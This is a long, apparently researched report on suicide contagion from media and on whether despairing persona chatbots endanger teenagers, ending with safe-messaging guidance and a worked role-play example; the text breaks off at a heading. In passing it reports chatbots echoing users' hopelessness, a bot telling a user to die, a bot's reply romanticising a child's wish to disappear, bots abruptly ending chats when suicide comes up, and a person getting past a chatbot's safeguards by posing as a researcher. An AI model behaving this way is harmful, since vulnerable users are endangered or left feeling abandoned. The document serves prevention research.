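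The rise among boys is poor evidence of contagion because it began too early. An effect on girls is plausible but hard to establish, because only about 36 American girls aged 10 to 17 died by suicide each month before the release, and a few more or fewer deaths can create or erase a pattern. The same doubt applies to the pooled 18% for fiction, since one of its two studies is the analysis of 10- to 19-year-olds. The reviewers reran the analyses from both studies for the pooled estimate, with a separate allowance for the month before release. This keeps March from distorting the comparison but doesn't explain why the March figure was high.

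National totals can also hide opposite effects on different viewers, since a series could comfort most of its audience and still endanger a few. Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues summarise a survey of more than 21,000 Facebook users who liked the series. Among those who already had suicidal ideation, 59% reported less of it after watching and 17% reported more. In another survey, of 87 young patients who had come to an emergency department while suicidal, about half had seen the series, and 51% of those believed it had increased their risk. The first survey covered fans and the second covered people in crisis, so neither represents viewers in general.

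### Stories of getting through a crisis

In 2010, Niederkrotenthaler and others gave the name "Papageno effect" to a fall in suicidal thoughts or acts after exposure to stories of people who got through a crisis. Papageno is a character in Mozart's opera *The Magic Flute* who is about to end his life when three boys talk him out of it. The researchers had compared different kinds of news report with the number of suicides that followed. Suicides fell after reports about people who had considered suicide and coped, as *Effects of media stories featuring coping with suicidal crises on psychiatric patients* recounts, and rose after reports that described a method, according to the summary in *When severe violence becomes a script*.

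A later Canadian study, *Is the narrative the message*, had a similar result. Suicides declined over time after stories of coping, increased after stories with harmful features, and changed little after stories with neither.

Such studies can't rule out that hopeful stories happen to appear in weeks when suicide risk is already lower. Randomised trials avoid this problem because chance decides who sees which story. *Effects of suicide prevention videos developed by and targeting adolescents* (Braun, Till and colleagues, 2021) reports a randomised trial with 299 people aged 14 to 19. About half watched a video in which a teenager overcomes suicidal ideation by getting help, and the rest watched one unrelated to mental health. All answered questionnaires before the video, straight afterwards and four weeks later.

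The first few trials of coping stories, which recruited from the general public or online, suggested that these stories reduce suicidal ideation. A meta-analysis cited in *Experiences of suicide survivors of sharing their stories about suicidality* found that people who are already vulnerable seem to benefit most, and that personal stories have clearer benefits than other prevention messages. Trials with a few hundred participants can measure changes in suicidal thoughts, but deaths are too rare for them to detect an effect.

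The American rapper Logic named a song "1-800-273-8255", which was then the number of the national suicide prevention Lifeline (now 988). *Is the narrative the message* reports that calls to the Lifeline increased greatly, and suicides fell, during the periods when people were discussing the song most on social media. The rise in calls makes the evidence that the song helped more convincing than a fall in deaths alone would, because calling is what the song encouraged. But nobody knows whether the callers had heard the song, or whether its message or just the number made the difference.

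### Three proposed mechanisms

Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues suggest three ways in which a report might lead to further deaths, and the support for each differs.

People may identify with the person who died. Psychologists distinguish identifying with someone similar in age, sex or circumstances from identifying with someone famous or admired. The larger rise in suicides after entertainers' deaths fits the second kind, as does the lack of a rise after the deaths of famous villains. But many of the studies of entertainers concerned a single, very prominent death, so the amount of coverage could explain part of the difference. Some direct evidence for identification comes from the emergency patients who had watched *13 Reasons Why*. Those who identified with the main character were more likely to think the show had increased their suicide risk.

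Repeated coverage may also make suicide seem a normal response to trouble. This idea is close to social learning theory, in which people pick up behaviour by watching others. Domaradzki cites an experiment in which college students' attitudes to suicide changed after they watched films about it. If exposure alone had this effect, more articles should lead to more deaths, but the studies of general coverage found no such relationship. They may have missed it because most looked only days ahead, and attitudes probably change over months.

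Finally, a report may bring a particular method to mind for someone already at risk. The best evidence for this is the 30% rise in deaths by the method reported, which is the larger of the two main estimates for celebrity news. The findings on *13 Reasons Why* support this explanation less well. Deaths by the method it showed were too rare to analyse, and the rise that Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues found was concentrated in a different method. If the series did contribute to deaths, it probably did so in some way other than teaching a method.

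### Are teenagers more susceptible?

Many researchers believe that suicidal thoughts and acts spread through news and fiction. Bridge and colleagues note that teenagers are still developing the ability to restrain risky behavior and strong emotions, in a discussion of watching a whole series in one or two sittings. Teenagers may also be especially prone to imitate people they resemble.

Phillips and a colleague found more suicides among American teenagers in the week after television news stories about suicide. *When severe violence becomes a script* reports that another team found prominent newspaper coverage, particularly when it described a method, was associated with the start of suicide clusters among adolescents. A cluster is a group of suicides unusually close together in time or place. Both American analyses that found a rise in suicides after *13 Reasons Why* found it only in the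 youngest age group.

That last result is weaker support than it looks, because Netflix made the series for teenagers and set it in a high school. Teenagers were therefore more likely both to watch it and to recognise themselves in it. After Robin Williams died at 63, deaths by the same method rose especially among men aged 45 to 64, according to a study cited by Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues. Resemblance to the person who died may matter as much as youth does. To separate the two, researchers would need to compare how teenagers and adults respond to the same story about someone both could identify with, and population studies rarely allow that.

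### Objections to the evidence

Nearly all these studies are ecological, meaning they compare totals for whole populations, so they cannot show whether the people who died had seen the report or programme. The *Casualty* interviews are an exception, though patients' explanations of their own behaviour may be mistaken.

The published studies may also be a biased selection. If journals printed every result, small studies would find effects above the average about as often as below it. Among the studies of celebrity deaths, Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues found too few with results close to zero, which suggests that some studies finding little or no effect were never published. The true rise may therefore be less than 13%. The estimate fell to 10% when they kept only one of three studies about Robin Williams, and also when they added the weaker studies. The results for deaths by the same method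 did not show a similar shortage of small effects.

Researchers may also choose to study the celebrity suicides that seemed to have the greatest impact, a problem raised in *A Study of the Impact of Thirteen Celebrity Suicides*, which examined South Korea. Pooling such studies would exaggerate the effect of a typical celebrity's suicide, even if every analysis were sound.

Counting the studies for and against doesn't settle much. Domaradzki classed 69 studies as finding harm, 16 as finding no effect, 4 as finding a protective effect and 9 as mixed. An earlier review of 55 studies found an apparent Werther effect in only 36% of them. A simple count gives careless and careful studies the same weight, and the result depends on which studies the reviewer includes.

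The null result for England and Wales is more informative, because the study used a standard method to examine the effect of a death that had seemed to increase suicides elsewhere. Pitman and colleagues suggest that Williams may have been less popular in Britain or that middle-aged men there may have had better access to help, but they have no direct evidence for either. A small effect is still possible, since deaths were about 5% higher than expected.

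A rise in suicides after shocking news may not involve imitation. In the first week after the terrorist attacks in Norway on 22 July 2011, which were news of mass murder, not suicide, suicides there rose by 105%, according to a study cited in *Position paper on symbiotic intelligence in healthcare* (Krumsvik, Høydal and Høydal, 2026). Shock or grief could likewise explain part of the rise after a beloved actor's death. But deaths by the actor's reported method rose more than suicides overall, and grief alone gives people no reason to choose that method. If people had only switched methods, the total would not have risen. Imitation is the simplest explanation for both findings, which is why the case for contagion is much stronger for celebrity news than for fiction.

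## Does the evidence on contagion carry over to a character that talks back?

The evidence on contagion carries over only in part. In experiments, a few minutes with a gloomy chatbot left adults in a lower mood than the same time with a cheerful one. Research suggests that hopeless conversations between friends can do lasting harm. But no published study seems to have tested whether a despairing character makes teenagers more likely to consider or attempt suicide. Readers in the United States who find this subject distressing can call or text 988.

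The argument for expecting contagion from persona chatbots has four steps:

1. Portrayals of suicide can lead to further suicides.
2. A character's despairing output resembles such a portrayal.
3. It also resembles the talk of a despairing friend, and suicidal behaviour and low mood can spread between friends.
4. A despairing character may therefore spread suicidal thoughts or acts too.

### Is a character's despair a portrayal of suicide?

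The evidence that portrayals of suicide cause deaths is fairly good for news of celebrity suicides but poor for fiction, and most chatbot characters are fictional. Most media studies followed reports of an actual suicide, so they apply mainly to chatbot stories in which someone dies by suicide and offer little guidance on characters that are merely hopeless.

A character that tells a user to die is encouraging a particular person to attempt suicide, so contagion is the wrong comparison. Developers have reason to prevent such messages whatever the research on newspaper coverage of suicide shows.

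*A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) describes three features that make a companion bot feel like a partner in a relationship. Its replies fit what the user has just written, the chats build up into a shared history, and a stable name and personality make the character seem like someone. A character in a book or film may have a rich personality but cannot reply. Research on contagion among friends may therefore be a better guide than research on television.

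### Suicidal behaviour among friends

Hill, Robinson and colleagues (2020), in *Association of suicidal behavior with exposure to suicide and suicide attempt*, pooled 34 studies of people whose relatives, friends or acquaintances had died by suicide or attempted it. They included only studies in which the exposure came before the outcome and excluded exposure through the media. People who had lost a friend or acquaintance to suicide had 2.42 times the odds of later suicidal behaviour (95% confidence interval 1.50 to 3.91). After a friend's attempt, the odds were 2.64 times as high (1.72 to 4.03). If, hypothetically, 4 in every 100 unexposed teenagers attempted suicide, about 10 in every 100 whose friend had made an attempt would do so.

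These differences are far larger than the 13% rise after celebrity news, but contagion may explain only part of them. Hill and colleagues used figures that were not adjusted for other differences between exposed and unexposed people. Two friends may attend the same violent school or drink heavily together, or they may have become friends because both were unhappy.

The results for suicidal ideation were less clear. Only two studies measured it after a suicide, and their pooled odds ratio of 1.85 was compatible with no effect (0.97 to 3.51). Hill and colleagues suggest that another person's suicide may matter most to people who already have suicidal thoughts, by weakening whatever keeps them from acting. That explanation depends on a real person having acted, and a character that talks of harming itself has not. However, a young user who believes the character is real may not see the difference.

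Even among people who know one another, contagion probably accounts for a small share of suicides. *Social Aspects of Suicidal Behavior and Prevention in Early Life* (Amitai and Apter, 2012) cites studies, mainly of adolescents, in which clusters accounted for at most 5% of suicides.

### Does depressed mood spread?

Friends often have similar levels of depressive symptoms, but the evidence that they pass these symptoms to each other is mixed. *Best friends' and adolescents' depressive symptoms in early adolescence* cites two reviews that pooled earlier studies. One found that peers had a small influence. In the other, only four of seven studies found that teenagers' symptoms grew more like their peers' over time.

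The main difficulty is that teenagers tend to befriend people like themselves and drop those who are different, as *Depression Socialization in Early Adolescent Friendships* explains, so two gloomy friends may have been gloomy before they met. But *Being Popular or Having Popular Friends, Which Is Better?*, a study of Chinese adolescents under chronic stress, found no significant preference for friends with similar symptoms.

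Following teenagers over time reduces this problem. *Spreading of healthy mood in adolescent social networks* found no evidence that teenagers without depressive symptoms were more likely to develop them if they had depressed friends. Friends with a healthy mood, however, made symptoms less likely to develop and recovery more likely. *Spreading of components of mood in adolescent social networks* (Eyre, House and colleagues, 2017) looked separately at components of mood such as sleep, appetite and tiredness, and found that teenagers with more low-mood friends were more likely to get worse on most of them. A friend's low mood may therefore lower a teenager's mood without leading to depression.

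Selection is harder still to rule out with a chatbot. A teenager who already feels hopeless may pick a gloomy character, and the character's replies then follow whatever the teenager writes. If both sound hopeless by the end of a chat, the transcript alone can't show how much either influenced the other.

### Dwelling on problems together

Co-rumination is going over the same problems with a friend at length and dwelling on bad feelings. *Problem Talk in Adolescence* reports that it predicts closer friendships but also more symptoms of depression and anxiety. One reason may be that sadness and nervousness rise during the conversation itself, particularly when neither friend tries to solve the problem or change the subject, according to *Effectiveness of a blended school-based mindfulness program for the prevention of co-rumination*. Support from a friend does not necessarily help, since *Perceived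 Support from Best Friends and Depressive Symptoms During Adolescence* found that in pairs of friends with relatively many depressive symptoms, more support went with a relative increase in symptoms over time.

The effects of co-rumination differ a good deal between teenagers. *Co‐Rumination as a Moderator Between Best‐Friend Support and Adolescent Psychological Distress* describes research that found two groups of frequent co-ruminators, both with plenty of support, but one with more depressive symptoms and the other with fewer. Van Zalk and Tillfors (2017), in *Co-rumination buffers the link between social anxiety and depressive symptoms*, followed 526 young people with an average age of 14. Among the more socially anxious, co-rumination with online friends weakened the link between anxiety and later depressive symptoms. This result counts against expecting chatbots to do harm in the same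 way, since a chatbot is more like an online friend than a classmate and may appeal to anxious teenagers.

Even so, co-rumination is probably the closest match for the most common fault in the test chats, in which bots went along with a user's hopelessness. *Illusions of Intimacy* (2025) compared users' messages with companion bots' replies. The replies matched the user's main emotion far more often than chance would predict, although the match was weaker for sadness than for joy. After a user's first strongly emotional message, the bots' replies became more emotional too. A chatbot can also continue for as long as the user does, whereas a human friend eventually objects, loses interest or has to stop.

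### Reasons to expect a stronger or weaker effect

A character can apply its hopelessness directly to the user's own life, while a viewer of a television series has to make that connection alone. The series also ends, but a user may read the same bleak opinions every night for months. Because the chats are private, nobody else is there to disagree.

Attachment to a character could strengthen the effect further. Namvarpour and colleagues analysed 3,930 Reddit posts about AI companions that a language model had classed as probably written by 13- to 17-year-olds. One user described a character that acted upset whenever the user planned to be away. Another felt guilty about liking someone at school because it seemed to hurt the chatbot, despite knowing it wasn't real. A third had a panic attack when the site was down. If users feel guilt and grief over a character they know is artificial, that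 knowledge may not protect them from its despair either.

Many of the accounts were favourable. One user found it easier to describe panic through a role-play scene than to tell someone about it, and another lost a way of coping when an app restricted minors. Nobody verified the users' ages, and the researchers had searched for posts about attachment, distress and overuse. The accounts therefore show what can happen, but not how often it happens. They also can't show whether anyone's suicidal thoughts changed.

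There are also reasons to expect a weaker effect. No real person has died, and there is no public mourning or prominent coverage to suggest that suicide brings attention. Users have some control over the story, since they can start a new chat, and some of the Reddit users rewrote messages they disliked. People can also enjoy gloomy fiction, as they do sad songs.

### Experiments on mood

The experiments on mood are the most convincing direct evidence, although their participants were adults. Researchers can assign people a gloomy chatbot at random, which they can't do with a teenager's friends, so the results can't be explained by depressed people choosing gloomy company.

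*The Dynamics of Emotional Chats with Bots* (Tadić, Gligorijević and colleagues, 2014) describes an experiment with chatbots that predate today's language models. In it, 91 people aged 18 to 52 chatted with a positive, a neutral and a negative bot for seven minutes each, in varying order. The participants knew they were talking to software, but the bot's manner still affected the mood they reported. It had less effect on how realistic or coherent they found the conversation. However, the negative bot was quarrelsome, not hopeless, and people used more angry words with it.

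Genç, Niforatos and colleagues (2026), in *The Bots of Persuasion*, came closer to testing despair. They randomly assigned 360 adults (average age 45) to three-minute chats with bots that asked for donations to a wildlife charity. The researchers had instructed the pessimistic bots never to mention hope and to focus on loss and death. People who talked to these bots rated their mood 1.85 points lower than people who talked to optimistic ones, and felt less in control. The bots' styles explained about 15% of the variation in mood, a sizeable share for so short a chat.

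The bots were gloomy about animals, though, not about the participant's future. There was no neutral bot, and participants rated their mood only after the chat, so part of the gap may reflect optimistic bots cheering people up. People also trusted the pessimistic bots slightly less. If teenagers react similarly, they may feel worse after talking to a despairing character without accepting its view of life.

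A chatbot can also improve someone's mood. In *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence*, Heffner, Qin and colleagues (2025) had 334 people discuss assigned topics with a chatbot while 193 others wrote journal entries on the same topics. Those who chatted were happier afterwards, especially when the topic was painful, such as depression or guilt. The bot partly matched each user's tone but was more positive than the user in 90% of cases, and on painful topics users gradually became more positive too. The more positive the bot, the happier the user was afterwards, even allowing for the user's own tone. So a bot more negative than its user could plausibly pull the user down, but Heffner and colleagues didn't test one.

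Contagion may not depend on talking back. *The Contagion of Psychopathology across Different Psychiatric Disorders* reviews laboratory studies in which people's mood fell after they listened to recordings of depressed people. It also cites a Facebook experiment in which changing how many positive and negative posts people saw had a small effect on what they posted. Brief sadness is common and usually passes, and none of these experiments checked whether the lower mood lasted or measured suicidal ideation.

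### Weeks and months of use

Studies of longer use have found little average harm. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) reports a trial in which people chatted with Replika or played word games for three weeks. According to the summary in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), the 183 participants showed no overall difference in loneliness, social health or relationships. Four weeks after the trial, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the chatbot.

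*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) reports a 28-day trial with almost 1,000 people. The effects of talking to ChatGPT by voice depended on how people felt at the start and how much they used it. The average effect could therefore be close to zero even if a few people were harmed.

The most relevant long-term study followed Character.AI users, although all were adults. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. People who used the app intensively at the start tended to keep doing so, and continued use was associated with lower well-being. The link was very small. Each standard deviation of extra use at the start (roughly the typical gap between a user and the average) was associated, through continued use, with well-being 0.03 standard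 deviations lower a year later.

Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the link to spending less time with other people. But they measured continued use, time with others and later well-being in the same survey, so unhappy people may have withdrawn from friends and turned to the app. The heaviest users were the least likely to return, which could have hidden some harm. The well-being questions covered topics such as loneliness and life satisfaction, not suicidal thoughts, and nobody recorded whether the characters were cheerful or despairing.

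### Reports of worse and better suicidal thoughts

The review *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* cites a survey of 3,466 American adolescents, of whom 13.0% reported that a chatbot had encouraged suicidal thoughts and 14.7% reported that one had encouraged self-harm. Younger adolescents reported both more often.

These figures are surprisingly high. Just over 60% of the respondents used chatbots, so if the 13.0% is a share of all respondents, about one user in five reported such encouragement. Some respondents may have counted a bot that discussed suicide clumsily or agreed that life was bad. Without the transcripts, nobody can separate those cases from a bot telling a child to die. The survey also doesn't show whether the messages made anyone's thoughts worse.

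Case reports are more detailed but even less representative. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* summarises a review of 36 cases reported in the media, in which adolescents accounted for a disproportionate share of the severe outcomes. That share may partly reflect news coverage, since journalists are more likely to report a child's death than uneventful chatbot use.

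Some users also report benefits. Maples, Cerit and colleagues (2024), in *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots*, surveyed 1,006 students who used Replika. Three per cent, or about 30 people, said that it had stopped their suicidal ideation. The chatbot may have helped them in the way that stories of coping appear to help (the Papageno effect), or it may just have kept them company when they were struggling.

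That result has serious limits, because there was no comparison group and suicidal thoughts often fade without any intervention. A survey of current users also misses those who stopped because the app made them feel worse. *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* contrasts the 3% with a test in which none of 29 commercially available chatbots responded adequately to a crisis. Both findings could be true, since a bot that comforts a lonely student most evenings may still fail in an emergency.

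The students' accounts and the teenagers' accounts both rely on people's own judgement of how a chatbot affected them, so it would be inconsistent to accept one set and dismiss the other. The 3% and the 13% cannot be compared to find a net effect, because the surveys asked different questions of different age groups.

### Why death statistics cannot settle it

Counting suicides among young users would not by itself show whether chatbots contribute to them. *42 attorneys general fight Character.AI’s plan to auction users’ chats* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company's planned sale of user data covers more than 2.1 million American accounts belonging to minors. If 6 in every 100,000 of those users died by suicide each year, there would be about 126 deaths a year even if the chatbots had no effect.

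That total would vary by chance. For rare events that happen independently, the typical variation is about the square root of the expected number, so here it is about 11 deaths. In 19 years out of 20, the count would fall between 104 and 148. A 13% rise, the figure for celebrity news, would add about 16 deaths and bring the expected total to 142, well within that range.

The rate of 6 is only illustrative. In their study of *13 Reasons Why*, Bridge and colleagues recorded 0.57 suicides per 100,000 people aged 10 to 17 in April 2017, which was 29% more than they expected for that month. Their expected figure works out to about 5.3 per 100,000 a year. The table shows the results for both rates. Its last row covers the whole country, using the 2,439 suicides at ages 13 to 19 in 2016 cited in *Exposure to Suicide in High Schools* and assuming that 9% of that age group used Character.AI.

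| Group | Deaths expected in a year | Typical chance variation | Extra deaths if users' risk rose 13% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 million users, at 6 per 100,000 | 126 | 11 | 16 |
| 2.1 million users, at 5.3 per 100,000 | 111 | 11 | 14 |
| All Americans aged 13 to 19 | 2,439 | 49 | 29 |

At the rate of 6, researchers would miss a 13% rise in about two years out of three, even if they knew the expected number exactly. They would need almost four years of data for an 80% chance of detecting it, and Character.AI offered minors open-ended chat for only a little over three years.

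The calculation treats every account as one child who uses the app all year, though some accounts will be dormant or duplicates, and it leaves out children who gave a false age. Suicides sometimes cluster, so the real variation is probably larger. The 13% comes from studies of roughly the month after a celebrity's death and serves here only as a plausible effect size.

A larger difficulty is that nobody knows how many deaths to expect among these teenagers. In the Jed Foundation's data, students who turned to AI for comfort reported more past suicidal thoughts. If this difference alone made users' suicide rate 13% higher than average, the death count would be the same as if chatbots had caused the rise, and more years of data would not help researchers tell the two causes apart.

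### Studies that could detect an effect

Suicidal ideation is common enough to study directly. In a 2023 government survey cited in *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents*, 20.4% of American high-school students had considered attempting suicide. With about 4,000 teenagers in each of two groups, researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 20.4% to about 23%. But comparing users with non-users would bring back the problem of selection.

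*AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, a research agenda, recommends following young chatbot users over time, including high-risk adolescents, such as those who have been hospitalized. Researchers would measure chatbot use and suicidal thoughts often enough to track changes within each person. They could then see whether a teenager's suicidal thoughts worsened after heavy use or whether heavy use followed a bad day. Such a study would also need the chat logs, with participants' consent, because hours of use don't show what a character said.

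A randomised trial would give the clearest answer about cause. Assigning teenagers to a despairing character would be unethical, but a developer could test a safeguard. Half the users would get a version whose characters step out of role and challenge hopeless statements, half would get the existing version, and everyone would get the same crisis help. If suicidal ideation then differed between the groups, researchers would know that what a character says can affect it.

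## What do safe-messaging guidelines ask, and can a character follow them?

Nobody seems to have tested characters that step out of role and challenge hopeless statements in a trial. Until someone does, developers' best guide is safe messaging, which means speaking about suicide in ways that lower the risk of contagion and encourage people to seek help. A character can follow most of the rules in a single reply, but doing so for months in a private chat with a teenager who may be unwell is much harder. Two suicide-prevention charities think minors should not have companion chatbots at all. Readers in the United States who find this subject distressing can call or text 988.

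### Who wrote the guidelines, and for whom

Most of the guidelines are for people who publish finished work. The World Health Organization (WHO) first issued advice for journalists in 2000. The fourth version, *Preventing suicide* (2023), lists six things to do and eight to avoid. WHO published separate advice for makers of film, television and theatre in 2019, and considers that the same core principles apply to them.

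In the United States, suicide-prevention experts and people from the entertainment industry wrote the National Action Alliance for Suicide Prevention's *National Recommendations for Depicting Suicide* in 2019. In Britain, Samaritans publishes *Media Guidelines for Reporting Suicide* (2026) for journalists.

The *#chatsafe* guidelines from Orygen, an Australian youth mental health organisation, are for young people themselves. They cover posting about one's own suicidal thoughts and responding to someone else's post. Robinson, Hill and colleagues wrote in *#chatsafe* that the first edition was needed because advice for media professionals was less likely to help young people, who discuss suicide with one another on social media. They also noted a lack of evidence about what makes such conversations safe, so the guidelines rest largely on expert opinion. The second edition, described in *chatsafe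 2.0* (2023), added advice for influencers and advice on livestreams, pacts and hoaxes. Of the older guidelines, Orygen's apply most closely to a chat because they cover replies, but that advice is written for people.

Advice written for chatbots is newer and less settled. The Jed Foundation's *Open Letter to the AI and Technology Industry* sets out rules for protecting young users, and Samaritans' *AI Chatbots* (2026) is a policy briefing addressed mainly to the British government and the regulator Ofcom. The American Psychological Association has also issued an advisory on AI and emotional support, and the Jed Foundation's *When Young People Turn to AI for Emotional Support* responds to it.

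Saltz and Leibowicz (2026), in *AI and Suicide Prevention*, found that AI companies did not agree on how to reply appropriately to a suicidal user. They wrote for Partnership on AI, a non-profit group that includes companies, charities and universities. One open problem in Partnership on AI's *How AI Companies are Handling Suicide and Self-Harm Today* is the use of clinical advice that experts developed for conversations between people.

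### Do guidelines change reporting, or save lives?

The best-known evidence comes from Vienna, where journalists dramatically covered suicides in one kind of public place between 1984 and 1987. In 1987 a campaign warned reporters of the possible effects and suggested other ways to cover these deaths. Over the next six months, suicides and attempts in those places fell by more than 80%, according to the National Institutes of Health's *Reporting On Suicide*. WHO reports a 75% fall in suicides in those places and a 20% fall in Vienna's overall suicide rate.

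These are before-and-after figures from one city, and if a campaign starts when deaths are unusually high, some decline is likely anyway. The 75% drop in one kind of suicide also probably doesn't account for the whole 20% overall fall. That kind would have to make up more than a quarter of all suicides in Vienna (0.20 divided by 0.75 is about 0.27), which seems unlikely for a single type of place. Either calmer coverage prevented other suicides too, or something else was reducing them.

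Later findings from Austria are harder to explain as coincidence. After campaigners repeatedly distributed the guidelines, reporting improved and the national suicide rate fell, most clearly in regions where the media cooperated closely. Studies in Australia, Canada, Hong Kong, Germany and Switzerland also linked guidelines to better reporting, provided that newsrooms put them into practice. This research didn't cover chatbots, but it gives fairly strong evidence that guidelines can improve what journalists publish. The evidence that they save lives comes mainly from Austria.

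### What a character should leave out

A newspaper article or a script usually has an editor. In Australia, programme makers can also send scripts, storyboards and draft productions to specialists for review, according to Mindframe's *Stage and screen*. A chatbot's reply reaches the user within seconds, and no person reads it first.

In this respect, a chat is more like the comments under a news article than the article itself. Samaritans advises news sites not to open comments on stories about suicide, partly because readers may romanticise the death.

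WHO is most concerned about descriptions of suicide methods, because they make it more likely that a vulnerable person will imitate the act. Samaritans points out that most people who attempt suicide survive and get a second chance at support, and that information about a more dangerous method can take that chance away.

A journalist can keep a suicide method from readers by leaving it out, but a chatbot user can ask for it, rephrase the question and ask again, or put the question inside a story. Saltz and Leibowicz describe a writer who got around a chatbot's safeguards during a suicidal crisis by posing as a student doing research. The Jed Foundation therefore wants AI systems to refuse role play and hypothetical questions that involve methods. WHO's advice to journalists is less strict, and lets them mention a method once, in general terms, if they decide they must. The stricter rule suits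 a chat, where the user can ask for more detail, and it restricts fiction very little.

Romanticising suicide can make it attractive to someone in distress. Samaritans gives the example of online comments that the dead person has gone to "a better place". Unlike a film, a character can romanticise the user's own death. If a user is in love with a character, its talk of being together for ever in another world could make dying sound like a reunion.

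Guidelines also warn writers not to present suicide as a solution. Samaritans adds that they should not present it as an understandable response to adversity, because this makes suicide seem like a normal reaction to distress. In a chat, the adversity is the user's own, and characters in the test chats often went along with whatever the user believed about it.

A character can still be kind. Saltz and Leibowicz explain that skilled clinicians accept a patient's pain as real and gently question the conclusions the patient draws from it. A clinician might suggest to a patient who feels like a burden that they look at the evidence for that together. A character can likewise call a user's misery understandable without calling death an understandable answer to it. By this standard, Gemini's reply to the simulated 13-year-old was unsafe, even though it sounded compassionate, because it treated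 her wish to disappear as a wish for peace.

The rule against giving a single cause for suicide is the hardest to follow in fiction. WHO advises that suicide always involves many factors, and that a simple explanation makes it easier for readers with the same trouble to identify with the person who died. The National Action Alliance for Suicide Prevention adds that most people who face even several of the troubles commonly linked to suicide do not die by it. But plots tend to run from one cause to one effect. If a user writes that her life is over because of a break-up, the character may well build the next scene around the break-up. A romantic character may also blame her unhappiness on its own absence. A chat does have an advantage over an article, because the character can ask the user what else is going on.

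WHO tells editors not to repeat stories about suicide unnecessarily. In a chat, repetition builds up as the user returns each night, so checking replies one at a time will miss it. A developer would have to track how often a character says hopeless things to the same person over several weeks. Safeguards also tend to weaken in long chats, according to Samaritans and to Saltz and Leibowicz.

### Showing hope and pointing to help

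The guidelines encourage stories about people who consider suicide and live. The National Action Alliance for Suicide Prevention says that 90 per cent of people who attempt suicide do not die by it, and it asks scriptwriters to show characters who survive. WHO cautions against portraying survivors as heroic or miraculous, because recovery may then seem out of reach to someone in crisis.

This rule has better support than most, from trials of coping stories and from the response to Logic's song. WHO reports that while the song was getting the most attention, calls to the crisis line rose 6.9% and suicides fell 5.5%.

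Those viewers and listeners got to the end of the story, but a chat may stop at its bleakest point because the user has to go to bed. A knight who finds a reason to live two scenes later doesn't help that user, so any reply with a hopeless line also needs some hope.

Most crises pass, and the National Action Alliance for Suicide Prevention suggests depicting a friend, neighbour or even a stranger who keeps someone safe until then. A persona chatbot could easily cast itself as that helper, but the Jed Foundation wants AI to direct young people to real human support. A character can follow both recommendations well or badly. To follow them well, it can include a neighbour who helped in its own story and ask about the people in the user's life.

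WHO recommends that articles give details of support at the end or, preferably, the beginning, and that they name only a few services, because a long list can overwhelm people. But a phone number is a small part of what clinicians offer. Saltz and Leibowicz contrast it with a safety plan, in which a patient and clinician together list warning signs, ways of coping and people to contact. They also cite research on adolescents with depression or anxiety in which a direct introduction to further care worked much better than an electronic referral. Some people avoid crisis lines because they fear the police or being kept in hospital against their will.

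A character's reply has to be safe whether or not the app adds a crisis number. No study seems to have tested whether the number undoes the effect of a hopeless message, but indirect evidence gives some reason to doubt it. WHO reports that people who read "myths versus facts" articles tend to remember the myths, so it advises journalists to lead with the facts and leave out the myths where possible. A teenager may likewise remember what a beloved character said about life and forget the crisis number below it.

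An app can also do harm by showing a crisis line number and ending the chat. *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (Judd, Vaz and Paeth, 2025) found that chatbots that withdraw when someone mentions suicide may leave that person feeling dismissed or abandoned and discourage them from seeking help again.

### Is it dangerous to ask?

According to WHO, talking openly about suicide does not lead to it and may prevent it, by giving someone other options or time to reconsider. WHO lists the belief that such talk encourages suicide as a myth, one that may make developers wary of having a chatbot ask a user about suicide directly.

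People who train helpers take the same view. Question, Persuade, Refer, a common course for the public, teaches people to ask whether someone is thinking of hurting themselves and has a plan, then to persuade them to accept help and tell them where to find it. A version of #chatsafe for parents explains why and when to talk about suicide with young people. Its advice includes staying calm and honest, and not feeling obliged to have a solution, according to eMHIC's *#CHATSAFE Guide To Help Parents And Carers Talk About Suicide*.

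WHO cites no study beside its statement, and all this advice is about people asking people. If a child answers "yes", a parent can sit with her and phone a doctor, but a chatbot can only keep writing. We don't know whether a question from a character has the same effect. Still, it is hard to argue that silence protects the user. She has usually hinted at the subject by the time the question arises, and a bot that doesn't ask can't tell a line in a story from a plea for help.

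None of this justifies a character raising death with a cheerful user, because telling her that life is pointless is different from asking how she is.

### A worked example

A chatbot might play a disgraced knight who long ago stopped expecting anything from life, and a 15-year-old girl playing his squire might write, "Is anything worth living for?"

In an unsafe reply, the knight tells her that he searched and found nothing. He praises her for seeing the truth so young, then speaks of death as a rest. The reply suits his character, but it also agrees with her hopelessness, romanticises death and offers it as a solution, possibly without any word that a simple filter would catch.

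He could stay in role and answer safely:

"The winter they took my shield, I'd have told you no, and I'd have meant it. But the miller's wife kept sending bread, and by spring I was mending her roof and arguing about the price. I still have bad nights. What made you ask?"

The knight is as gloomy as before, but he now describes a time when he was wrong about the future. His recovery is partial and ordinary, and it began with another person. He doesn't claim to be the squire's only friend. Samaritans' *Suicide prevention communications guide* recommends a similar balance for hard-hitting messages, which can also show that change is possible and that people are not alone.

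Liao and colleagues scored their test chats for seven protective behaviours as well as harmful ones. The knight's reply shows some of the protective behaviours, such as listening without judgment and reframing the problem. But the knight gives no crisis resource and does not try to find out whether the girl is safe, so the reply would be inadequate if she were asking for herself.

In that case the bot should break character:

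"I'm pausing the story. I'm an AI, and I'm asking about you, not the squire. Are you having thoughts of suicide? You can call or text 988 at any time. It's free and confidential. Are you safe right now, and is there someone you could talk to tonight?"

An app would need to give the right crisis line number for the user's country. The ending follows a protocol in *Risk and Refusal* (2026) that clinicians developed for replying to worrying posts. Under this protocol, the model should mention the crisis line, then gently ask whether the writer is safe and can contact someone. It should not mention any risk level that a screening system has assigned.

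### When to stay in role and when to break it

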